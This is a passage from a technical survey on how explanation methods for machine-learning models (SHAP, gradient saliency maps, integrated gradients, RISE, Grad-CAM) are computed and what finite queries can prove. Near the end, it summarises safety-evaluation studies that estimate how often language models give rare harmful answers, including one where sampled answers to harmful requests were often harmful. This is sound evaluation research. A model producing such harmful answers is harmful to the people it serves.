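A sampler that picks two of the four customers has a one-in-six chance of picking the two approved ones. Both attributions would then be zero even though the procedure had evaluated every coalition without error, so drawing more coalitions could not correct them.

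Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, treat the background distribution as part of the quantity being estimated. They use 100 background rows, as is common in the software's official tutorials. One of their credit datasets has ten features, so a single explanation can require up to 102,400 queries (1,024 coalitions times 100 rows). Explaining 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

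Randomly sampling n rows gives an error proportional to 1/√n. Baniecki and colleagues illustrate this with a relative error of 10% for about 100 rows and 1% for about 10,000. Their alternative, "compress then explain", uses an algorithm called kernel thinning to reduce n rows to about √n that together resemble the full dataset. It often needs two to three times fewer queries than random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

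They also prove that, for each coalition S, the error in v(S) is at most the model's largest possible output multiplied by the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far the chosen rows differ from the full dataset. The proof first smooths both sets of rows into continuous distributions. The bound compares the small sample only with the dataset, so it does not cover next year's applicants if they differ from the dataset. Smaller errors also do not guarantee a stable ranking of features. Hwang and colleagues still saw the top-ranked features change between runs with this method.

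### How close the estimates get

An estimator is consistent if it reaches the value it estimates once the sampler has covered every coalition. Kernel SHAP is consistent, but a user can't tell from this alone how accurate an estimate from a thousand coalitions is. In *Shapley Values*, Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) describe how the error approximately follows a normal distribution for large samples. They check this on an example with four features, small enough to calculate the exact values.

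The first guarantee for a limited number of samples came with a modified method. Kernel SHAP draws very small and very large coalitions most often. With ten features, about 39% of its draws have one or nine known features. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, replace these probabilities with leverage scores, a standard measure of how much each row matters to a regression. The scores turn out to have a simple form, in which every coalition size is equally likely. One or nine known features then make up only 22% of the draws. For d features, a permitted error ε and a failure probability δ, their method Leverage SHAP needs on the order of

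d log(d/δ) + d/(εδ)

coalition values. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distance between the estimated and the exact attributions is then at most εγ times the squared length of the exact list of attributions. The factor γ measures how badly even the best linear function fits the coalition values. Models with strong interactions between features therefore need more samples, and in Musco and Witter's experiments the errors of all regression-based methods did grow with γ.

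Musco and Witter tested the methods on eight datasets, using tree models whose exact SHAP values they could calculate. On a dataset about communities, with ten coalitions per feature, the mean relative squared error was 0.118 for basic Kernel SHAP, 0.023 for the standard software and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. An error of 0.014 means the distance between the estimated and exact vectors of SHAP values is about 12% of the exact vector's length. Averaged over the experiments, Leverage SHAP had half the error of the standard software.

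Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, then proved a guarantee for Kernel SHAP itself. Their result covers both methods, and it puts the number of samples needed for an error below ε at the order of

γ′/(δε²) + η log(d/δ)

Here ε is the permitted error, measured as a plain distance between the two lists of attributions. η is d log d for Kernel SHAP and d for leverage scores, and γ′ depends on the coalition values and the sampling probabilities. Halving ε quadruples the first term. Up to logarithmic factors, Kernel SHAP's guarantee is never worse than that of leverage scores and can be much better for some models. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, again with tree models, no method was best overall.

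These bounds show how the number of evaluations needed grows, but they don't give an error bar for a particular explanation, because they leave out constant factors and because γ and γ′ depend on the values of all coalitions, including unevaluated ones. They also take v as given, so they don't include the error from sampling background rows.

More recent estimators fit more complex functions than linear ones. RegressionMSR fits boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, and then corrects for the trees' errors. Without this correction, a fitted model of the wrong type may never converge to the right values, even with unlimited queries. OddSHAP, the method of Fumagalli and colleagues, uses boosted trees only to find important combinations of features, then runs a regression on the odd part alone. The table gives the estimators' mean squared errors with about 100 coalitions per feature.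 The outputs have different scales, so errors can be compared only within a column.

| Method | DistilBERT, 14 features | Vision transformer, 16 features | Crime data, 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 0.00012 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.000035 | 0.75 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.000031 | 0.000010 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.000013 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over eight tasks, but RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate on the two transformer networks shown here. Which of the two a user picks matters far less than using either one instead of plain permutation sampling.

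### What an exact value leaves open

A convergence result guarantees that an estimate is close to its estimand. The estimand is a weighted average of differences between coalition values, and many different models can have the same average. Lowering the loan network's constant from 1.5 back to 0.5 makes one feature enough for approval, and whichever feature comes first then produces the whole change:

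| Applicant | Loan network (both needed) | Altered network (one is enough) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 |
| Savings only | 0 | 1 |
| Income only | 0 | 1 |
| Both features | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP attributions for the last applicant | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The two networks give opposite decisions for everyone who has exactly one of the features, but their exact explanations for the approved applicant are identical, and both satisfy completeness. The networks' value functions differ only in the even part, which does not affect Shapley values.

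Linearity relates the attributions of whole models to each other, so it does not help to recover the missing outputs. It does not justify predicting the model's output for an applicant by adding up the attributions of the features that applicant has. For an applicant with only high income, that sum is 0.5, which is wrong for both networks.

In this small example, the procedure queries the model on "income only" and "savings only" while calculating the attributions. Those two answers would settle the matter, but the averaging discards them, so a user would learn more about the model from a list of the queries and their answers than from the attributions.

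You can learn more from exact SHAP values if you already know something about the model. If the bank states that its model is linear in the two features, the values 0.5 and 0.5 determine every output relative to the baseline. Similarly, Günther and colleagues find that, by their measure of informativeness, SHAP explanations reveal nothing substantial about a decision tree of unlimited depth but are informative if you know that the tree is shallow.

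## How saliency maps are computed

LIME and SHAP often need thousands of queries for one explanation. Most saliency maps instead start from the gradient, which takes a single backward pass through the network. Others, such as occlusion and RISE, query the network with parts of the image covered, as LIME and SHAP do.

### The gradient map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin with a linear model, which scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixel values. In such a model, the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image x₀ its score S for a class behaves approximately as if it were:

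S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + w · (x − x₀)

Here w is the gradient at x₀. To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each slope and, for colour images, keep only the largest of a pixel's three values (red, green and blue). The brightest pixels are those where a tiny change would alter the score most. Their entry in the 2013 ImageNet challenge used such maps to locate objects and failed on 46.4% of the test images. The winning entry, which had learned from marked object locations, failed on 29.9%. The slopes are clearly related to where the object is, although a network can also rely on the background.

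Displaying the map involves further choices. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that a few pixels often have such steep slopes that the rest of the map looks black unless the extreme values are capped. They also found that dropping the signs of the slopes gives clearer maps of photographs, perhaps because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one have slopes of opposite sign.

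### Where the slopes stop being valid

Many image networks apply the function max(0, z), called ReLU, at each unit. A unit is "on" if z is positive and "off" otherwise. As long as no unit switches, the network is exactly linear, and *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) describes the gradient as the weights of that linear function. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes how the units cut the space of inputs into pieces. Each first-layer unit makes one flat cut, and later layers divide the pieces further. The gradient at an image describes the network exactly throughout the piece that contains the image, but neighboring pieces generally have different gradients.

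The loan network has one such unit, max(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, 0), and approves an applicant if the result is positive. For the applicant with high income and high savings, the unit gives 0.5 and both slopes are 1. The linear formula with these slopes gives −0.5 for an applicant with high savings but not high income, while the unit gives 0. The formula stops holding at the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, about 0.35 from the approved applicant. Anyone with the weights can prove that it holds at every point within that distance. No other applicant is that close, because the nearest one is at distance 1.

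Hanin and Rolnick give the general formula for this distance. It divides the gap between each unit's input and its switching point by the length of that input's gradient, then takes the smallest result. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, the distance is roughly one divided by the number of units. The gradient map doesn't include this distance. A network that computed x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 without the ReLU would have the same output and slopes at the approved applicant, but its slopes would hold for every input. By itself, a gradient map therefore describes the network's behaviour at only one input.

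Slopes can also change between images that look the same. Smilkov and colleagues moved in small steps from a photograph to a slightly noisy copy that a person could not tell apart from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the slopes for a single pixel changed considerably.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

A slope can be zero even though the feature determines the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

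f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose a function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would mark x as irrelevant, even though moving x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1. A common variant called gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, also gives 0 here, because 0 × 2 = 0.

Integrated gradients adds up the slopes on the way from a baseline x′ to the input x:

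IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is feature i's average slope along this line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature moves. In the example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. The distance is 2, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Like SHAP, integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).

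A program approximates the integral using evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the total and adding points if the error is too large. This check can show that there are too few points, but not that the baseline is bad, because completeness holds for every baseline.

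"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses a black image as the baseline for image models and an all-zero embedding for text models. It recommends a baseline that scores near zero and also contains no signal. The score alone is not enough, because someone could craft an image of a microscope that scores zero for "elephant". With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black in the input doesn't change between the two images, so its attribution is zero however much the network depends on it.

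The straight line from the baseline to the input is also a choice. For min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the whole output to x₁, while SHAP gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective". They argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties, but other researchers later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then showed that the method is unique under several revised sets of properties.

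Integrated gradients takes all its evidence from one line, which matters even in the loan model. The line from "neither feature" to "both" passes only through points where x₁ = x₂. The unit is off for the first three quarters of the line and has a slope of 1 in each input after that, so income and savings get 0.25 each. Now add a second unit, max(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, 0), to the first. It is off all along the line, so the attributions stay at 0.25 each, even though the new network approves everyone with high income and its output is the same with or without high savings. SHAP with the same baseline attributes the full 0.5 to income, because it also queries the model on applicants who have only one of the features. An integrated-gradients attribution is a statistical claim about average slopes on a single line, and an applicant who is not on that line can be an exception.

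### SmoothGrad and its link to LIME

SmoothGrad deals with fluctuating gradients by averaging them. It adds noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every pixel, calculates the gradient for the noisy copy, repeats this n times and averages the results. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with σ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged this by eye because they had no correct maps to compare with. The noise can push pixels outside their valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) finds that such samples add noise to almost every SmoothGrad map, in a proportion as high as 12.6%.

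The result is a statistical claim about inputs drawn from the noise distribution. In the saturation example at x = 2, a noisy copy has a slope of 1 if it falls below 1 and 0 otherwise. With σ = 1, 16% of copies fall below 1, so the expected slope is 0.16. With σ = 0.5, the expected slope is 0.023, and about a third of runs with 50 copies would give exactly zero because no copy falls below 1. Sundararajan and colleagues make a similar objection to LIME, whose samples may also all fall in the flat section.

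The resemblance to LIME goes further. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, define a variant called C-LIME. It draws noisy copies as SmoothGrad does, but instead of calculating gradients it queries the network and fits a linear function to the outputs. They prove that with unlimited samples both methods give feature i the same attribution:

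cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ²

Here a is a random noisy copy and cov is the covariance, which measures how much the feature and the output rise and fall together. This is the standard formula for a regression slope, which covers C-LIME, and for SmoothGrad it follows from Stein's lemma, the theorem that the covariance of normal noise with a function's output equals σ² times the function's average slope. In the saturation example with σ = 1, a line fitted to unlimited queries would therefore also have a slope of 0.16.

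The theorem requires that the features are continuous and that both methods sample from the same normal distribution. C-LIME must also fit by ordinary least squares, with no distance weights, no binning and no penalty such as the Lasso. Standard LIME doesn't meet most of these conditions. It switches words or superpixels on and off, so its attributions can differ from SmoothGrad's no matter how many samples both use.

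The methods also differ in how many samples they require under Agarwal and colleagues' bounds. The number grows slightly faster than the number of features for C-LIME, but only with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad. In their experiments, about 100 samples were enough to make the two methods' explanations similar, but the networks had only ten units per hidden layer and at most 15 input features. They also prove that, as the number of samples goes to infinity, the explanations of two nearby inputs cannot differ by more than the distance between the inputs times the network's steepest slope divided by 2σ. This bound holds for all such pairs, but it limits how much the explanation changes, not what the network outputs for the second input.

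### Occlusion and RISE

Occlusion produces a saliency map without gradients, by covering parts of the image. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, that probability fell sharply, and if a ball in the picture stayed visible, the network classified the image as "tennis ball". Each value on an occlusion map records the result of one query and has no sampling error. But it is valid only for a grey square of that size at that position, and two squares at once might have a different effect.

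RISE covers many parts at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define a pixel's importance as the network's expected score when a random mask leaves that pixel visible. Masking pixels independently would allow far too many masks, and small scattered changes can also have large, odd effects on the score. The sampler therefore works on a coarse grid:

1. It keeps or removes each cell of a 7 × 7 grid by coin flip.
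2. It enlarges the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, blurring the edges between cells, and cuts out an image-sized piece at a random position.
3. It multiplies the image by this mask, which darkens the removed parts, and queries the network.
4. After thousands of masks, it adds them up, each weighted by the network's score, and divides by the number of masks times their average value.

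For RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. Covert and colleagues point out that a pixel's value in the map is exactly the average score with that pixel visible only if the masks' blurred edges are ignored. The value describes an average over pictures with about half their content missing. When a network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Sampling made other maps noisy, especially when objects differed in size.

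The two loan networks from the SHAP section, which require either both features or just one, show how differently these methods summarise similar queries. Removed features are set to 0, and the applicant has both:

| | Both needed | One is enough |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, income and savings | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Occlusion, income and savings | 1 each | 0 each |
| RISE, income and savings | 0.5 each | 1 each |
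| RISE, a feature that the network ignores | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Occlusion distinguishes the two networks that SHAP could not, but it makes both features of the second network look unimportant, because the network can rely on either one when the other is hidden. RISE gives a positive value even to a feature that the network ignores, equal to the average score over all masks. Income and savings exceed this value by 0.25 in both networks. Software usually rescales a heatmap to its own lowest and highest values, so the two networks would produce identical pictures.

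RISE did better than LIME, sliding-window occlusion and Grad-CAM on both networks in a test that blacks out pixels in order of importance and measures how fast the class probability falls. The test somewhat favours RISE, because it removes pixels much as RISE's masks do.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) builds its map from activations, the numbers that units inside the network produce for the image. In a convolutional network, the last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern and roughly preserves its position. For each feature map, Grad-CAM calculates the slopes of the class score with respect to the map's values and averages them into one weight. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

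Grad-CAM takes one run of the network and part of a backward pass, typically a tenth or less of the computation that occlusion needs. With VGG-16, its grid has only 14 × 14 cells, so the map can show where a cat is but not its stripes. Grad-CAM also sets negative values to zero, so an area that counts against the class looks the same as one that has no effect. Like a gradient map, a Grad-CAM map is computed at one input, and its slopes describe only the effect of small changes to the activations. Neither calculation shows how much the map depends on what the network learned, so researchers test that by randomising the weights.

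### Vision transformers and language models

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them as tokens, which exchange information through a mechanism called attention. In a benchmark of 13 attribution methods, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) finds that gradient, perturbation and Grad-CAM-type methods largely carry over from convolutional networks, though Grad-CAM-type methods need the tokens rearranged into a grid. Two methods designed for attention, Attention Rollout and AttnLRP, worked on only one of the transformers tested, the older ViT-B/16. *HiLRP* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM fails on transformers with linear attention, a cheaper variant, because its attributions don't add up correctly and agree poorly with Shapley values. The paper uses these criteria to promote its own method, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

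In language models, the slopes are calculated with respect to the numbers in a token's embedding, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. Gradient × input remains common. *ABLE* (2026) uses it by default, partly because it needs just one forward and one backward pass per question. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) tests it on six models alongside occlusion and a fitted surrogate.

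Integrated gradients is more controversial for language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) concludes that it "performs poorly for LLMs". Embeddings near the baseline of zeros are unlike anything in the training data and have large gradients, so they dominate the integral. In one example, the method gave most of the credit to the early tokens, which obscured "Columbia", the word that mattered.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids the zero baseline by using a model trained to fill in masked tokens. The mask token's embedding serves as the baseline, since the model has learned to treat it as missing information. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) similarly starts from a fully masked prompt, and its attributions add up to the effect of inserting the prompt at each step of writing. Using masks makes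 the baseline realistic, but training masks whole tokens, so a blend of half mask and half word may still be unfamiliar to the model.

For long answers, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) attributes each generated token to all earlier tokens, then further averages these scores over pairs of sentences. A long sentence with one decisive word can therefore score lower than a short one whose words all matter a little.

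## What a finite number of queries can prove

LIME, SHAP and saliency maps all examine a network at a limited number of points, and missing a single point can matter. Suppose a sampler queries three of the four rows of the loan model and misses the applicant with high savings only. (Ten coin-flip queries miss that row about 6% of the time.) A linear surrogate has an intercept and two coefficients to adjust, so it can match three rows exactly. The result is g = 0 + 0 · income + 1 · savings:

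| High income | High savings | Queried | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |

The explanation fits every query perfectly, so measuring the fit does not reveal the error. A user would conclude that only savings matters and would expect the model to approve an applicant with savings alone, but the model refuses that applicant. If the sampler had missed "income only" instead, the explanation would have attributed the decision entirely to income. Two runs on the same applicant can therefore give opposite explanations that both fit perfectly.

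### Two networks with the same answers

The three answers are consistent with the loan model, but also with a model that approves everyone with high savings. No calculation that uses only these answers can determine which of the two models produced them.

The same problem arises for any network and any finite list of queries. With thirty yes/no features, pick an input z that nobody has queried and add one unit to the network:

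max(0, number of features that match z − 29)

This unit outputs 1 at z and 0 at every other input, so adding a multiple of it to the network's output can reverse the prediction at z and change nothing else.

For continuous features, a small bump of the form max(0, 1 − D/r) works the same way, where D is the sum of the absolute differences from z and r is smaller than D at the nearest queried point. ReLU units can compute this exactly. The bump is zero around every queried point, so the two networks also have the same gradients there, and the argument covers gradients calculated at any finite number of points. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help either, because both networks give the same answers and so lead to the same next query.

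The queries alone cannot prove a claim about every input in a region if some of those inputs were not queried. The second network may be contrived, and training may hardly ever produce it, but showing this requires separate evidence about training.

### What random draws establish

Random draws can establish statistical claims. If the inputs are independent draws from a named distribution and the outputs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of a sampled average:

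P(|sampled average − true average| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives n ≈ 1.84/ε². An auditor who wants to estimate an approval rate to within three percentage points, with at most a 5% chance of a larger error, needs about 2,050 random applicants, or about 18,400 to get within one point. The formula doesn't depend on the number of features or the size of the network, which is why sampling works so well for averages.

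A tighter bound applies when every draw agrees with a rule. If the rule fails for a share p of inputs, the probability that n independent draws contain no exception is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.3% and n = 1,000, this is about 5%. After 1,000 draws without an exception, we can say with 95% confidence that exceptions make up at most 0.3% of the distribution. For n draws, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In a million applications, 0.3% is 3,000. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million draws without an exception, and no finite number of draws lowers it to zero.

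The rule has to be chosen before the inputs are drawn. If someone tests 100 rules that each fail for 0.3% of inputs, about five of them will pass all 1,000 draws by luck.

Both bounds, like an anchor's precision, hold only for the distribution the draws came from. Suppose 99.9% of a bank's high-income customers also have high savings, and the model rejects the rest. There is then a 37% chance that 1,000 draws from these customers contain no exception to the rule "high income leads to approval". More draws would only bring the estimated share of exceptions closer to 0.1%, which may be far too low for other applicants.

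### Assuming that the output changes slowly

To carry the answers over to unqueried inputs, one needs an assumption that rules out hidden bumps. The obvious candidate is a limit L on how fast the output can change:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · distance(x, y)

The loan network compares the sum x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 with zero. Let the distance between two applicants be the largest difference in any one feature. The sum then changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, so L is 2. The sum is −1.5 for the applicant with neither feature, so it can't reach zero within a distance of 0.75. One query and the value of L therefore prove a refusal for every applicant with both values below 0.75, including fractional values. The proof doesn't cover the applicant with savings only, who is at distance 1.

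Now suppose that each of d features ranges from 0 to 1, and someone wants to know the output everywhere to within ε. Every input must then lie within ε/L of a query. Each query covers a cube with sides of length 2ε/L, so filling the whole space takes at least (L/2ε)ᵈ queries. Fewer cannot guarantee the result. If all the answers happen to be 0.5 and some input lies further than ε/L from every query, a bump that respects the limit L can still change the output there by more than ε. The table uses L = 1 and ε = 0.1:

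| Features | Random queries for the average output (95% confidence) | Queries for every output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 185 | 25 |
| 5 | 185 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 185 | 9.8 million |
| 20 | 185 | 95 trillion |

Queries also cannot establish the value of L, because the steepest change observed is only a lower limit on it. Someone with the network's weights can calculate an upper limit, and solver-based proofs also use the weights.

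### Auditing explanations from outside

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove how much data it takes to check local explanations. In their hypothetical example, a company gives each job applicant a decision and an explanation, and applicants suspect that the explanations are made up. The applicants, or an organisation acting for them, pool their decisions and explanations and look for contradictions.

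Recall that they treat an explanation of x as a region Rₓ paired with a simple classifier gₓ. The local loss is its error rate within the region:

P( gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ ∈ Rₓ )

Here x′ is drawn from the distribution of real data. The explanation's local mass is the probability that such an x′ falls inside the region, and the locality λ is the smallest local mass of any explanation the company gives. A region that contains only x has zero loss but is useless.

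The auditor tries to estimate the share of inputs whose local loss reaches a threshold γ, such as 10%, because an average loss, though simpler, could not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. The auditor can't choose the inputs and sees only n random ones, with their predictions and explanations. The estimate may be off by up to ε₂, and the threshold by up to a proportion ε₁.

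The lower bound applies to any auditing procedure and almost any data distribution. Write ε for the larger of the two tolerances, which must be below 1/48, and let γ be below one third. There is then a model and a set of explanations with locality λ for which the auditor's estimate is wrong with probability at least one third whenever

n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

with fixed constants c₀ and c₁. For small ε, this is close to 1/λ. The explanations that defeat the auditor have the same simple form as those of Anchors. Only inputs inside a region provide evidence about its explanation, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct the model so that even the first few of these provide no information at all. Without that step, an auditor might have combined weak evidence from many regions.

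They also give a procedure that succeeds with a number of inputs of the order of

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

up to logarithmic factors. It splits the inputs into two groups and uses the second group to test the explanations given to the first. This bound also grows as 1/λ, so when locality falls to a tenth, the auditor needs roughly ten times as much data.

The region an explanation covers can be tiny even for simple data. In their example, the inputs lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, with a third of the probability on each. The model outputs −1 on the middle sphere and +1 on the other two. An explanation consists of a ball and a linear classifier, which is how they interpret gradient-based methods. A large ball contains curved pieces of several spheres, which a flat boundary can't separate, while a small ball contains almost no data. They prove that if an explanation for a point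 on the outer sphere has a local loss below 1/6, its local mass is at most 3^(1−d). For d = 20, that is 3⁻¹⁹, or about one in 1.16 billion, so an auditor would need over a billion inputs to expect even one inside the ball.

The lower bound describes the worst case, using spheres constructed for the proof, so a particular company's explanations may be easier to check. For real images, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue from published examples that saliency maps are too specific to one image to describe others, but they don't measure any localities. They consider Anchors auditable on tables with few columns. The theorems don't cover SHAP because it is unclear which region a SHAP explanation would describe.

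They conclude that an auditor can succeed in high dimensions only with more access, such as to the model's parameters or the training data. They leave open which kind of access would be enough. Hoeffding's inequality gives part of the answer. An auditor who can draw realistic inputs from inside a chosen region and query the model on them needs only about 2,050 queries to estimate one explanation's local loss to within three percentage points, however small λ is. When λ is small, the hard part is producing realistic inputs from the region. Even a low local loss would not make an explanation trustworthy, since an explanation that is accurate within its region could still mislead in other ways.

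### When explanations save queries

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) get a much more favourable result in *XAudit* by changing the assumptions. Their auditor chooses the queries, receives truthful explanations and knows the type of model. The auditor must find out whether the model is sensitive to one feature, such as a postcode that might stand in for race. A model is sensitive to a feature if changing that feature alone changes the prediction for at least one input.

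Testing random pairs works for any model. If more than a fraction ε of pairs get different predictions, about (1/ε) · ln(1/δ) tests will find such a pair with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05 this is about 3/ε, the same rule as before, so detecting a fraction of 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs.

For a linear classifier, a single query can prove which features the model uses if it returns a counterfactual, the nearest input with a different prediction. The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the difference between the input and its counterfactual is proportional to the model's weights. Suppose a bank's linear rule approves applicants when income plus savings exceeds 1.5 and ignores the postcode. For any refused applicant, the counterfactual raises income and savings by equal amounts and leaves the postcode unchanged. Because the rule is linear, one such counterfactual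 proves that the postcode doesn't affect the decision for any applicant.

Anchors help less. In the worst case, learning a linear classifier with d features takes on the order of d · log(1/ε) queries with or without them, because the points an anchor covers may add no new information. In experiments, though, typical anchors reduced the number of queries considerably. For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues use the path that led to each prediction as the explanation, and the number of queries grows at most in proportion to the number of nodes in the tree.

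The one-query proof depends on the bank's model being linear. A neural network might ignore the postcode near one applicant and use it near another, and the counterfactual for the first applicant would look the same as if the network ignored the postcode everywhere.

### Estimating rare outputs

The 3/n bound is too weak when the exceptions are both very rare and very harmful. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to do better with the same number of queries. They estimated how often small language models, with one, two or four layers, would rate a particular token as the most likely next one. The inputs came from eight distributions of random text, such as hexadecimal strings or fragments of Python code. They ran each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, to get reference values, and chose tokens with probabilities between one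 in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only 2¹⁶, or 65,536, runs. With that many runs, plain sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero, and the 3/n bound shows only that the probability is below about one in 22,000.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then weights each hit to correct for this. An input that produces the rare output and is 10,000 times more likely under the new distribution than the original counts as only 1/10,000 of a hit. The simpler method uses gradients to adjust the probability of each input token separately. The other moves from one whole input to another, so it can also find combinations of tokens that matter together.

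A third method works without finding a single input that triggers the output. It records the model's internal activations, splits each into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent. Importance sampling was more accurate in these experiments, and both approaches beat plain sampling.

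Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search for examples, because the search can be hopeless. If a model computed the cryptographic hash function SHA-256, nobody could find an input that produces a given output, but treating the outputs as random would give a good estimate of that output's probability. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on how well the assumption of randomness holds.

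Parulekar and Liu point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that the original comparison adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, and the recombination method's estimates were too high. Their own method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones, just as nine successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten, have a combined probability of one in a billion. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. Which method did best depended on how heavily the score penalised underestimates.

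One can also estimate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) do this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They start from the distribution of the inputs and use the weights to calculate how its averages, covariances and higher-order statistics change from layer to layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of their method were around 10 to 100 times more accurate than sampling, in mean squared error, for the same amount of computation. For rare events with probabilities of about two in a million, the method had a relative error below 30% while using as much computation as 5,695 samples. However, these networks had random weights, and the theory covers only such networks. Wu and colleagues expect trained networks to require a different treatment of the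 structure that training creates.

Large language models usually sample their words at random, so even a fixed prompt can produce rare outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always picked the most likely token, but 74% got at least one harmful answer when 10,000 answers were sampled for each request. Importance sampling with a deliberately unsafe version of the model needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the results of plain sampling.

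Improving on plain sampling depends on predicting which partial answers will lead to a rare output. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model partway through its answers, use a signal to pick out the partial answers that seem likely to lead to the rare output, copy those and drop some of the others. They adjust the weights of the remaining answers so that the estimate is right on average, whatever signal they use. But on one story prompt, where the rare output had a probability of about one in 80,000, the best signal made the method only about twice as efficient as plain sampling. With a random signal, it was less than a fifth as efficient as plain sampling, and 91% of the runs gave an estimate of zero.

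In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict what will happen with many more prompts than they test. They measure how likely each test prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities, assuming that the extremes follow a particular mathematical curve. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of misuse for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. They also assume that the later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Much can depend on this second assumption. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no intention of tricking the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

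## What attributions fail to show even when computed exactly

Even if a bank could calculate every SHAP value and every integral without error, it would have only one number per feature, while its customers want to know things like whether a higher income would help them. Several theorems concern which of these questions exact attributions can answer. The results are mostly negative for large classes of models, and the main dispute is how far they apply to networks that people actually train.

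### One feature, two models

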